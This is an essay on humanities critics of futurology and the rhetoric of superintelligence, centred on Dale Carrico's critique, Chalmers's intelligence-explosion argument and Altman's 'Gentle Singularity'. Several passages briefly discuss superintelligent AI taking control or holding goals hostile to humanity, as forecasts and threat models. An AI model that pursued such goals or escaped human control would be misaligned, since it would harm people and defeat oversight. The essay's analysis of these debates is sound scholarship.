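# Humanities Critics of Futurology and the Sales Rhetoric of Superintelligence

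## Futurology, superintelligence and the people who argue about them

Futurology is professional or amateur writing that predicts where technology is taking society. The boldest futurologists expect superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Since the 1960s, scattered critics, most of them trained in philosophy, rhetoric, literature, linguistics or the study of religion, have argued that such predictions work less as forecasts than as salesmanship, wish or faith. The forecasters reply that their predictions rest on an argument, which critics do not refute by mocking the people who hold it.

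The two sides clashed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) recounts the events. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told a BBC interviewer that this figure was "not unreasonable". The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described Coxon's post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry.

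Much of the criticism that followed did not address Hubinger's number. Ball, a science writer, thought the AI industry had set the terms of the debate and reporters had assumed that the people who build a technology must know best what it will do. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The writer Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), treated the warnings as publicity, since a machine that could end humanity also sounds worth enormous investment. Yet Futrelle (2026), writing from the same side of politics in *The Nation*, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, so suspicion of corporations evidently does not settle whether to take the warnings seriously.

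People even disagreed about Coxon's standing. Ball calls him a junior researcher. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, but he finds the label "entry-level" absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

### What the words mean

The critics use "futurology" more narrowly than most people do. The rhetorician Dale Carrico regards it as a promotional genre presented as prediction. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he distinguishes a mainstream form (think-tank reports, boardroom scenarios, TED talks) from a "superlative" form that promises superintelligence, vastly longer lives and an end to scarcity.

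Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, but definitions vary. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Singularity* (2012), notes that some writers use the term for human-level AI to distinguish it from programs that excel in one narrow domain, though he himself writes "AI". Seymour in Jacobin uses "AGI" for a system that exceeds people in virtually every intellectual domain, which other writers would call superintelligence. People who agree about what existing machines can do can therefore still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

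"Singularity" is a looser term still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced it in 1983 and made the case at length in a NASA symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He meant the point at which technology creates minds greater than human ones and the old models of the world stop working. He thought this could happen in four ways: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", people joined closely to machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Other writers use the word for any technological change too fast to foresee or, very strictly, for speed and intelligence going to infinity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses a middle sense, an explosion of intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a cleverer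 one.

Transhumanists want people to use technology to exceed human limits of lifespan, body and mind. They differ in their priorities. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) sorts their hopes into the "three supers" of longevity, intelligence and wellbeing, though wellbeing gets little attention. Some put their faith in genetics and others in uploading minds to computers. A libertarian wing with ties to Silicon Valley stresses the individual's right to upgrade, while a left-leaning wing worries about who gets the upgrades. Thomas calls those who stress fast progress in AI "singularitarians". Their best-known writer, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, rejects the transhumanist label.

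### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The central argument about superintelligence is older than most of the vocabulary now used to discuss it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

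Good's better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers and Danaher both end the quotation there, but Vinge includes the condition that follows, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not simply warning about it.

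Chalmers turned this into an argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to name the one to reject:

1. Within centuries there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human being.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human being. Chalmers writes this as AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He writes this as AI++, or superintelligence.
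4. So superintelligence will come, within centuries or not much longer, unless something defeats it.

Each line includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers defines the term narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly empty if everything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater.

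Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will in time be able to emulate it closely, and the emulation would be AI. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people working with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Both assume that nothing non-mechanical is essential to how the brain works, which Chalmers thinks likely but not settled. He also defines intelligence as what a system can do, judged from its outputs, which sets aside whether a machine really understands anything. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

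The second premise depends on people reaching human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. Emulating a brain more faithfully only produces a closer copy of that brain. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

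The third premise makes Good's reasoning explicit. It starts with a maker, AI₀, and the first greater-than-human system, AI₁, which is more intelligent by a gap of δ. Suppose that any system smarter than its maker by at least δ can build something at least δ smarter than its maker could build. Then AI₁ can build an AI₂ at least δ smarter than itself, AI₂ can build AI₃, and enough steps lead to superintelligence. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

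The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains hold steady or shrink. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth passes a hundred times the starting level, which Chalmers suggests as a possible bar for superintelligence. In his example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting level, however many generations follow. Good's paragraph gives the reader no way to tell which case applies to the real world.

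The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a companion argument about speed in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are AI programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, then three. Speed would then double infinitely many times within four years. That is physically impossible, but Chalmers argues that the process might still run a long way before it hit a physical limit, since human brains are probably nowhere near one.

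Some critics deny that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises along with it. He admits that the link is a real question in each case, that it is easier to believe for science than for happiness, and that calculation may be more closely tied to intelligence than wisdom is. Much of the humanities case concerns the capacities he is least sure of. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the IEET, a transhumanist institute, that Chalmers would not say what AI, AI+ or AI++ meant. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with human beings and a mouse.

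Danaher points out that even a sound argument for superintelligence would support a prediction of catastrophe only with two further theses: that such a machine would probably have goals opposed to ours, and that nobody can avoid building it. He put the chance of greater-than-human AI at about 75 percent and thought hostile goals more likely than not. He was most pessimistic about whether people could avoid building it, because a technology that promises strategic advantage tends to get built.

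### From Dartmouth to the superintelligence laboratories

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) records Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would outstrip people and take control. John McCarthy and three colleagues then named artificial intelligence in their proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Good's papers followed, but academics mostly ignored them. The idea gained a following outside universities. In the late 1980s Max More and other Californians founded the Extropian movement, an early form of organised transhumanism, whose mailing list brought together many of the later forecasters. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its stated aim, in Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's bestseller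 *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. By then companies had taken up the subject. According to Seymour in Jacobin, fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The company Safe Superintelligence and Meta's Superintelligence Labs, which opened in 2024 and 2025 respectively, are named after the goal. In September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an episode that opens Amber Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026).

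### Critics and forecasters

Carrico trained in rhetoric and reads futurist prose much as a literary scholar reads any genre. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the earliest major critic, argued that human skill does not consist in following rules. Shannon Vallor, also a philosopher, holds a chair in the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh. Robert Geraci and Beth Singler, both scholars of religion, compare expectations of superintelligence with older hopes and fears about the end of the world. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Their allies with technical backgrounds include Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, and the physicist Richard Jones, who has written against transhumanist hopes for nanotechnology.

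The forecasters also have varied backgrounds. Good was a statistician, Vinge taught mathematics, Kurzweil builds machines and Yudkowsky is self-taught. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind current AI. Chalmers and Bostrom are philosophers, so the humanities are represented on both sides of the debate. Some of the liveliest exchanges involve neither humanities scholars nor engineers. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the psychologist's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) continues Pinker's side of the argument and insists on distinguishing AI safety from AI doom.

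### Four claims that need separate evidence

Critics often conflate four claims: that superintelligence is impossible, that it is not near, that talking about it does harm, and that the people who talk about it have bad motives. The first claim implies the second, but otherwise none of them implies another.

Few people argue outright that superintelligence is impossible. Chalmers names J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Roger Penrose, who held that no computer could emulate human thought. But Penrose allows that the brain is an exotic physical mechanism, so nothing he says rules out building another. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) makes a more careful claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* than the title suggests. He writes that nobody knows how to make superintelligent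 machines, or whether they are possible.

Newport firmly asserts that superintelligence, if it is possible, is many key innovations away, and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough to reach it. This is compatible with Good's argument. Chalmers accepted that argument in 2010 while saying that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100. Claims about how far away such AI is imply a date, so events can refute them, and the AI of December 2026 is far closer to meeting Chalmers's first premise than anything that existed when he wrote.

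The harm done by talk of superintelligence is a separate question, which concerns its effects on laws, budgets and public attention. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor recounts asking Bengio at a September 2023 conference how a system without empathy or self-reflection could be "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. She agreed with him that unpredictable AI in infrastructure and defence is dangerous and needs governing, but objected that the word hides what people value in being human. Sinha thinks such language derails law and policy. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan objects to a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep everyone safe. All three could be right about the damage even if superintelligence arrived next year, because a true warning can still draw attention away from other matters.

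Accusing futurologists of bad motives is easy, but concluding from their motives that their forecasts are false would be the genetic fallacy. Carrico finds something "suspiciously akin to fraud" in both kinds of futurology. Danaher, who takes the arguments seriously, remarked in 2012 that some apocalypticism among researchers was useful for fundraising. Neither observation bears on whether the forecasts are correct, and neither does sincerity. Seymour, writing in Jacobin, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe every word, and still thinks they are helping to sell the thing they fear.

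## Reading futurist writing as rhetoric

Carrico asks what a piece of futurist writing gets its readers to accept, whether or not the writer is sincere, and he thinks the writer controls that only in part. For example, during a small quarrel on Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, in September 2007, the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov pointed him to a short text that listed four views of technology: that it will lead to extremely good outcomes, to extremely bad ones, to neutral ones, or to extreme outcomes of either sort. In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), Carrico rejected all four. Each makes "technology" the subject and "will lead" the verb, so a reader who picks any of them has already agreed that technology is one thing and that it moves toward an outcome by itself. This wording leaves out the people who fund, test, regulate and sell particular inventions.

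The list's author complained in the comments that Carrico was reading too much into a quick wording. He then argued, more persuasively, that anyone who predicts the future and has some idea of what would be good is also predicting how good technology's effects will be. Carrico answered that a text's meaning depends on its readers as well as its author, and that Anissimov had found the list useful enough to recommend. Carrico was right about the wording, but more careful wording would have left the predictions intact.

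### "Technology", progress and destiny

Carrico's 2013 essay in the journal *Existenz* presents this way of reading as seven distinctions. He does not call them original, but he thinks they are easy to grasp, that futurologists regularly ignore them, and that futurological writing would fail if its writers kept all of them in mind at once.

Carrico begins by separating particular technologies from "technology" in general. Particular artefacts and techniques exist, some in daily use, some discarded and some still seeking funding. People stop noticing the familiar ones, such as clothes and farmland, and keep the word for whatever still seems new. Because technology in general doesn't exist, Carrico thinks it means very little to call somebody pro-technology or anti-technology. Nor can technology in general accelerate, though some lines of research speed up while others stall. He takes from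 the geographer David Harvey the idea of a fetish, a thing that people credit with powers belonging to those who make and use it. From the critic Roland Barthes he takes the idea of myth as speech with the politics removed. Someone who says that technology is changing office work, for instance, makes a series of decisions by employers sound like a natural process.

This is a useful correction to many TED talks, but it does not affect the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good's reasoning concerns one kind of machine and one activity, the design of machines, so its strength does not depend on anyone using "technology" in the singular.

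Carrico treats progress in the same way. Progress is always toward some end, and people disagree about ends. Speaking of progress without naming the end obscures that disagreement, usually to the benefit of whoever is already in charge. His main example is "enhancement", a favourite transhumanist word. Schooling that raises exam scores but makes students less critical enhances something, and so does surgery that makes a face more conventionally attractive but less distinctive. People dispute whether either is an improvement, and Carrico thinks the word persuades only as long as people forget that dispute.

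Progress without a stated goal easily turns into destiny, something that will arrive whether or not anybody wants it. Carrico complains that futurists treat Moore's law this way. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling roughly every two years, and Carrico says futurists take this as a guarantee of human-level AI and then superhuman AI, however poorly they understand intelligence. If their understanding is wrong, he thinks faster chips are no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing heap of sand, or even of abacuses. He also lists other things that people once called inevitable, including nuclear power too cheap to meter and the paperless office.

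Those are good examples, but the comparison to a heap of abacuses assumes its own conclusion. Whether more computing power makes AI more capable has to be tested by experiment and can't be settled by analyzing the word "inevitable". The charge also doesn't apply to the more careful forecasters. Chalmers, for one, made his conclusion conditional on the absence of defeaters such as a ban, so he did not claim that it was inevitable.

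### From network security to a "Robot God"

Mainstream futurology deals largely in trends, which Carrico distrusts. He accepts that every real discipline makes models and that models let people form expectations and plan. But he sees a trend as a story that someone constructs in retrospect and then projects into the future, and he calls projected trends "prescriptions masquerading as descriptions". He regards the scenario, futurology's other staple, as science fiction without the plot or characters, with only the setting left for readers to imagine themselves in.

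Superlative futurology goes further. In his 2007 exchange with Anissimov, Carrico described it as having three features that reinforce one another. It focuses on an idealised far future at the expense of present problems. It gives technology the kind of significance people once looked for in religion. And it encourages people to identify with a particular future when they should be deliberating about it. Anissimov had assumed Carrico doubted that technology could change the world very much. Carrico replied that it obviously could, and that saying so hardly counted as an insight.

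In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he also offers a theory of where the superlative promises come from, starting from an old difficulty in theology. Believers hold that God is all-knowing, all-powerful and wholly good, but these attributes are hard to reconcile. A being that already knows everything that will happen seems unable to do otherwise, and one that is both good and all-powerful seems to have no excuse for the state of the world. Carrico proposes that superlative writers reduce each attribute to a technical promise, much as a child makes God imaginable by picturing an old man with a long beard. Each promise takes its emotional force from the divine attribute and whatever sense it has from some ordinary concern, which the 2013 essay supplies.

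| Divine attribute | Superlative promise | Forms it takes | Ordinary concern behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | The singularity, "Friendly AI" | Network security, user-friendly software |
| Omnipotence | Supercapacitation, often meaning superlongevity | Enhancement, uploading, technological immortality | Medical research, access to healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Nanotechnology, energy too cheap to meter | General welfare in a world of scarcity |

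A discussion of network security, for example, might turn into one about superintelligence. A real security problem involves particular people, including whoever runs the server, whoever wants to break into it, and whoever has to pay for a repair that will probably be partial. The superlative writer moves from this problem to problem-solving in general, then to a machine that solves every problem, and no longer has to say whose network it was or who paid. Carrico calls the imagined machine a "Robot God" and its organised admirers a "robot cult".

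As an example of superabundance, a reader of the blog cited some enthusiasts who argued that nobody need worry about water, because nanotechnology would let people pave the deserts with solar panels and use the power to desalinate the sea. The reader objected that access to water depends on politics and economics, and that paving a desert would do damage of its own.

The scheme is better at explaining why superintelligence appeals to people than at showing that the idea is incoherent. Carrico thinks the old contradictions make the superlative imagination incoherent in principle, but they arise only for unlimited attributes. The superintelligence in Chalmers's argument is far above human intelligence but still finite, so it involves no paradox. Carrico concedes that no technology could deliver the unlimited versions, so his charge of incoherence applies to little beyond the claims of enthusiasts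 who promise everything. Even his account of the appeal relies on resemblance alone. Two ideas can be similar without one coming from the other, and he offers no interviews or surveys to show what motivates believers.

A commenter on the 2007 post raised a harder case. Suppose there is a substantial chance that today's five-year-olds, though not today's fifty-year-olds, will live in good health for a thousand years. Then a health service deciding whose deaths to prevent has a reason to favour the children, and it cannot weigh that reason without some model of the far future. The commenter asked whether Carrico would call this letting an uncertain future dominate the present. Carrico answered that he had nothing against foresight, models or imagination, as long as they reflected the diversity of the people affected, and he recommended "a fragmentation or multiplicity of scenarios". Six years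 later he mocked planners who offer four alternative futures at once for peddling "counterfeit complexity". He might say that those planners let established actors choose the scenarios, which is a fair complaint about who plans but does not help the health service decide how much priority to give the children.

### Nature's defenders and "The Future"

Carrico is almost as critical of people who fear the superlative future as of people who want it. He calls the first group "supernative" because they defend a natural human condition that new technology threatens. His example is C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, written during the Second World War, which he partly admires. Lewis saw that "Man's power" over nature is a power some people hold and may or may not share with others. But Lewis also imagined a class of "Conditioners" who would redesign human nature so thoroughly that nobody could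 ever revolt again. Carrico notes that Lewis took the eugenicists' boasts at face value, although such boasts had repeatedly come to nothing.

Carrico thinks the two camps resemble each other in a worse respect. Transhumanists presume to know what an optimal human being would be, and their opponents presume to know what a natural one is. Carrico calls both positions eugenic, because either way a few people decide which bodies and lives are acceptable, regardless of what the people living them want. Such comparisons are easy to overdo. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two recent books, Ćirković (2026) attacks a related pairing, between transhumanism and antihumanism, as a false symmetry. Carrico's two camps also differ, since someone who wants a treatment banned and someone who wants it available are asking for different laws, even if their prose is similar.

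Carrico offers politics as the alternative to both camps, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt. She argued that the worth of a scientific achievement such as space flight is not a scientific question, and that citizens have to settle it in everyday language. She also placed great weight on birth, because each new person can begin something that nobody foresaw, and each act has consequences that nobody can know in advance. Carrico's last distinction, between "futurity" and "The Future", builds on these ideas. "Futurity" is the openness that exists now because many different people are still arguing over and remaking a world they share. "The Future", with its capital letters and definite article, is a single destination that somebody projects from a narrow part of the present and presents as everyone's. He ends the essay by contrasting "having thoughts and making bets".

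This is why Carrico (2016) opens a series of tweets with the slogan "Every futurism is a retro-futurism". He argues there that futurology reassures the powerful by making technological struggle look coherent, and consoles people who know they will die by giving that struggle a destiny. The physicist Richard Jones made a milder version of this argument in 2007, writing that futurism is really about the present and the hopes and fears people have for their society.

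Sound predictions, however, are also projections from the present, including forecasts of further warming. Carrico is unlikely to dismiss those as a distorted image of the present, since he writes that temperatures are "ominously rising" and that climate change already costs more and more. On his own account, the difference must be that climate scientists have a model that others can test. He could reasonably ask whether AI forecasters have one too, but he would need to examine their methods to find out, and he prefers to analyze their prose.

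### A dilemma for Michael Anissimov

Carrico observes in the 2013 essay that futurism is a subculture as well as a body of writing, and that "what looks like close reading" to a critic can feel like hate speech to a member. He still thinks critics can fairly examine a writer's place in the subculture. Max More, the Extropian leader, wrote philosophy but also ran a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Carrico wants readers to consider how those roles shaped what More wrote and how he answered his critics.

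Anissimov belonged to the subculture and did not object to the scheme. In 2009, when he was speaking for the Singularity Institute, he called superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought them extremely hard to achieve but "seemingly inevitable" as long as civilisation kept progressing and did not blow itself up. He wrote that there was no guarantee of reaching them in our lifetime, "but why not try?"

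In a long reply on Amor Mundi, Carrico denied that these were goals at all. He argued that if Anissimov means better healthcare, software and manufacturing, nearly everyone already favours those and millions of people already work on them, so no movement is needed to affirm them. But if Anissimov means something at odds with that work, such as a machine that will solve all our problems for us, he cannot borrow the credibility of the scientists doing that work.

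Carrico adds that hearing a superintelligence will one day fix everything doesn't help anyone struggling with a particular security flaw. If a belief makes no difference to what anyone does in a laboratory, he concludes, expressing it really serves to show fellow believers that they belong together. He says he would have no complaint about this as poetry or even as religion, but he objects when people offer it as science and when they treat the political disagreements it skips over as already settled.

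Anissimov replied in the comments, mostly with good humour. He called Carrico's distinction between practical and moral speech "BS" and said he was too lazy to put on a front. He asked how talk of Friendly AI, the institute's name for superintelligent AI with benevolent aims, could serve oil companies or military contractors better than ordinary lobbying did. He offered ageing research as a counterexample, claiming that most gerontologists regarded ageing as a mystical and unstoppable force. Treating it as an engineering problem, he argued, would direct research toward its biochemical foundations, which could be useful even if nobody ever lived indefinitely.

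Carrico called the description of gerontologists "utter nonsense", and he may well have been right about them. But the example shows that an ambitious aim can rely on ordinary methods and still change which problems researchers choose and when they consider their work finished, a possibility his dilemma leaves out. Carrico had partly admitted this in 2007, when he wrote that the immortalists might at least increase medical research in ways that improved healthcare for everyone, but he made no similar concession to the singularitarians.

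Later events have undercut another part of the reply. Carrico wrote in 2009 that no serious scientist or policymaker shared these preoccupations, and that the organisations behind them had no serious money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since described his firm as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, and its employees write software and run experiments like other engineers. They fit neither half of the dilemma, because they do ordinary research in pursuit of the superlative goal. The dilemma still works against people who only keep announcing that the goal is possible.

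Another commenter, Mitchell, agreed with the transhumanists about what technology could achieve, but called Carrico the most helpful opponent they had ever had. He reduced the whole critique to the slogan "YOU CANNOT ESCAPE FINITUDE, ERROR, OR POLITICS." Most forecasters could agree with that, including those who fear superintelligence, whose fear is roughly of an AI that makes errors and answers to nobody.

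### Does transhumanism need superlatives?

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with Carrico about superlatives but disagreed with almost everything Carrico concluded from them. In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (2008), Cannon rejects absolute infinity but says that Carrico, in his "faith in human finitude", treats finitude as absolute. Cannon writes that he has experienced the infinite at least as often as the finite, but has never experienced either in pure form. He believes in a God who is still progressing in knowledge and power.

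A year later, in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), Cannon turned this into an argument about transhumanism. Carrico had suggested that transhumanism without the superlatives would just be his own "technoprogressivism", which Cannon summarises as a commitment to universal healthcare and pro-choice politics. Cannon answers that a theology whose God is still progressing has no superlatives but is not humanism. In the same way, a transhumanist who gives up absolutes can still want lives far longer and minds far greater than anyone now has, which is different from wanting good healthcare. He also defends the myth and religious attitude that Carrico considers cult-like, writing that they move people who would otherwise stop. He would bet on something like transhumanism or Mormonism to outlast "any ideology that expresses itself most fully in eloquent moderation".

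The analogy gets transhumanism out of the theological scheme. It does the same for superintelligence as Chalmers defines it, since his definition requires greater intelligence, not unlimited intelligence. Max More seems to have gone some way in this direction too, since the 2025 essays on his blog, *Extropic Thoughts*, include "The Non-Singular Singularity" and "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". But in defending transhumanism this way, Cannon concedes Carrico's other charge, that the movement works like a religion and gains its strength that way. He also does not say what a non-superlative transhumanist would do that a medical researcher would not, so he leaves the dilemma unresolved.

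### Henry Ford's four moves

Carrico's method is easiest to judge on a particular text, and he supplies one in *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007). He explains there that extreme writers make it easier to see how respectable ones work, much as Ayn Rand's novels make it easier to understand politicians who have never read her. His respectable example comes from a 1929 book by Henry Ford. Ford wrote that machinery was accomplishing what people had failed to do by preaching, propaganda or the written word. Aeroplanes and wireless crossed every border, he said, and together with the motion picture they would soon bring the world "to a complete understanding". He also predicted a United States of the World: "Ultimately it will surely come!"

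Carrico finds four moves in this:

1. Ford gives the machine the preacher's job.
2. He has it overcome all limits.
3. He mistakes something parochial for something universal.
4. He slides from an overconfident "soon" to the messianic "surely".

Carrico then quotes a 1944 newspaper column in which George Orwell made fun of writers who kept announcing the "abolition of distance", a phrase already fashionable before 1914.

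The passage makes two predictions. Ford correctly predicted that aircraft and radio would connect the world physically. He also predicted that this contact would lead people to understand one another, but ten years later many of them were at war. The four moves appear in both predictions, so they cannot explain why the second failed.

We can look for the same moves in Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which he posted on his blog in June 2025. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," borrowing the point of no return around a black hole to describe a product cycle. The hardest move to find is giving the machine the preacher's job, since Altman does not compare AI with preaching. In the closest passage, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) reproduces, he calls scientific progress the biggest driver of overall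 progress and expects enormous gains from AI that speeds it up. Altman's AI only does faster what scientists already do, whereas Ford thought the machine succeeds where persuasion failed.

Altman acknowledges limits more than a reader might expect. He puts humanity on a "long arc of exponential technological progress", in a passage TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes, and says the future can be vastly better than the present. But he also says that people still die of disease and that getting to space is still difficult. He expects people in the 2030s to love their families and "swim in lakes", a phrase that Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* ridicules.

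Altman presents the parochial as universal, mostly through his pronouns. He writes that "humanity" is close to building superintelligence, although a handful of companies are doing the building and he runs one of them. The opening paragraphs, which Clark (2025) posted to an Extropian mailing list, use "we" in several senses. Altman means the public when he remarks that most of "us" do not talk to AI all day, but he means the laboratories when he writes that "we" have recently built systems smarter than people in many ways. When he mentions the insights that "got us to" GPT-4 and o3, "us" means OpenAI, since both are its products. A rhetorician notices these shifts and a forecaster skips them, but they matter because a reader who accepts the pronoun is included in a project without being asked.

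Altman takes the slide from "soon" to "surely" further than Ford by placing the decisive moment in the past. He says that the takeoff has started and that the "least-likely part of the work is behind us". Yet he also gives dates, which Ford's passage never does, so readers can check his predictions whatever they think of his prose. Zeff (2025) reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year* that he expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, and Xony's *Sam Altman on Singularity* adds that he thought useful robots possible by 2027.

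Altman's most distinctive habit, which is missing from Carrico's list, is to make an enormous claim and immediately play it down. Zeff calls this a classic of Altman's futurism, which builds up the promise of AGI while making its arrival sound undramatic. In Carrico's terms, the habit combines the two kinds of futurology he took care to separate, by making a superlative promise in the soothing tone of a corporate report.

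Readers with little else in common also noticed Altman's persuasion, without using rhetorical theory. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, observed that the persuasion begins with the essay's title. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine when by default it would not. A writer for Ars Technica, in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), thought many of Altman's statements sounded more like "hustles" than attempts to think. Mowshowitz's complaint is the most telling because he read the essay as salesmanship even though he took superintelligence entirely seriously.

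### A visionary paper that was largely right

In April 1968, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist at MIT, and Robert Taylor, who ran the computing office of the US Defense Department's research agency ARPA, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. It opened with the promise that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face (Licklider and Taylor 1968). Networked computers hardly existed at the time. About a thousand people used the half-dozen shared machines of the kind they had in mind, and each machine served its own local community.

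"The Computer as a Communication Device" makes all four of Ford's moves, and more openly than Altman does. It admits that some of its authors are confident "to the point of religious zeal". It predicts that online communities will form around common interests rather than a common location, a version of the "abolition of distance" that Orwell was already tired of hearing about in 1944. It presents the habits of a small circle of researchers as everybody's future. You will not send a letter, you will seldom telephone, and a program called OLIVER will know your friends, your values and whose opinion you care about. By the last page, life is happier for the online individual, and unemployment has disappeared "from the face of the earth forever" because the whole world has plenty of work in "an infinite crescendo of on-line interactive debugging". The line about debugging is surely a joke, but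 it also mistakes the researchers' own job for the destiny of mankind.

They were right about most of the technology but wrong that unemployment would disappear. ARPA's planned network of 14 computers became the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. Electronic messages replaced most letters, and people now find companions through shared interests. Gizmodo's *How We Imagined the Internet Before the Internet* compared OLIVER to Siri and Google Now, but the AI agents of 2026 are a closer match.

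Unlike Ford's passage, the paper includes arithmetic. The authors priced an hour online at $1 for the console, $5 for a share of the processor, 70 cents for storage, $3 for transmission and $1 for software, or just under $11, assuming a person used the console and files 160 hours a month. At a quarter of that use, the price rose to about $16. They compared this with a day trip by air from Boston to Washington. The fares came to $64, and they valued the four hours of travel at another $64, so each of the eight working hours in Washington also cost $16.

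The cost of processing had fallen by half or more every two years for two decades, so they projected that three more halvings in six years would bring $5 down to less than 65 cents. They thought a network of useful size could exist in six years at the earliest, and only "if everyone got onto the bandwagon". Transmission was not getting cheaper nearly as quickly, and they expected it to become the largest cost soon, which they called the strongest damper on their hopes. They also saw that the benefits would depend on whether being online was a privilege or a right, which is the kind of question Carrico asks.

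The cost argument extrapolates a trend, and Carrico says an extrapolated trend is a story and not a model. But this trend had twenty years of prices behind it, a stated rate, and stated limits on where it applied. Carrico's general objection to trends would have ruled it out along with Ford's United States of the World.

### Whether style separates true forecasts from false ones

On this evidence, extravagant rhetoric is not a sign of poor prediction, since the most extravagant of the three texts has the best record. A sober style is not much of a guide to accuracy either. The newspaper report *'Planes of the Future* summarised a speech that Ford gave in Washington in December 1928. He said that aeroplanes "may" be as common in ten years as motor cars had been ten years earlier. This prediction was hedged, had a specific timeframe and was free of preaching, but it was badly wrong. In the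 same speech and the same tone, he correctly predicted that aviation would move away from small personal craft and towards large planes.

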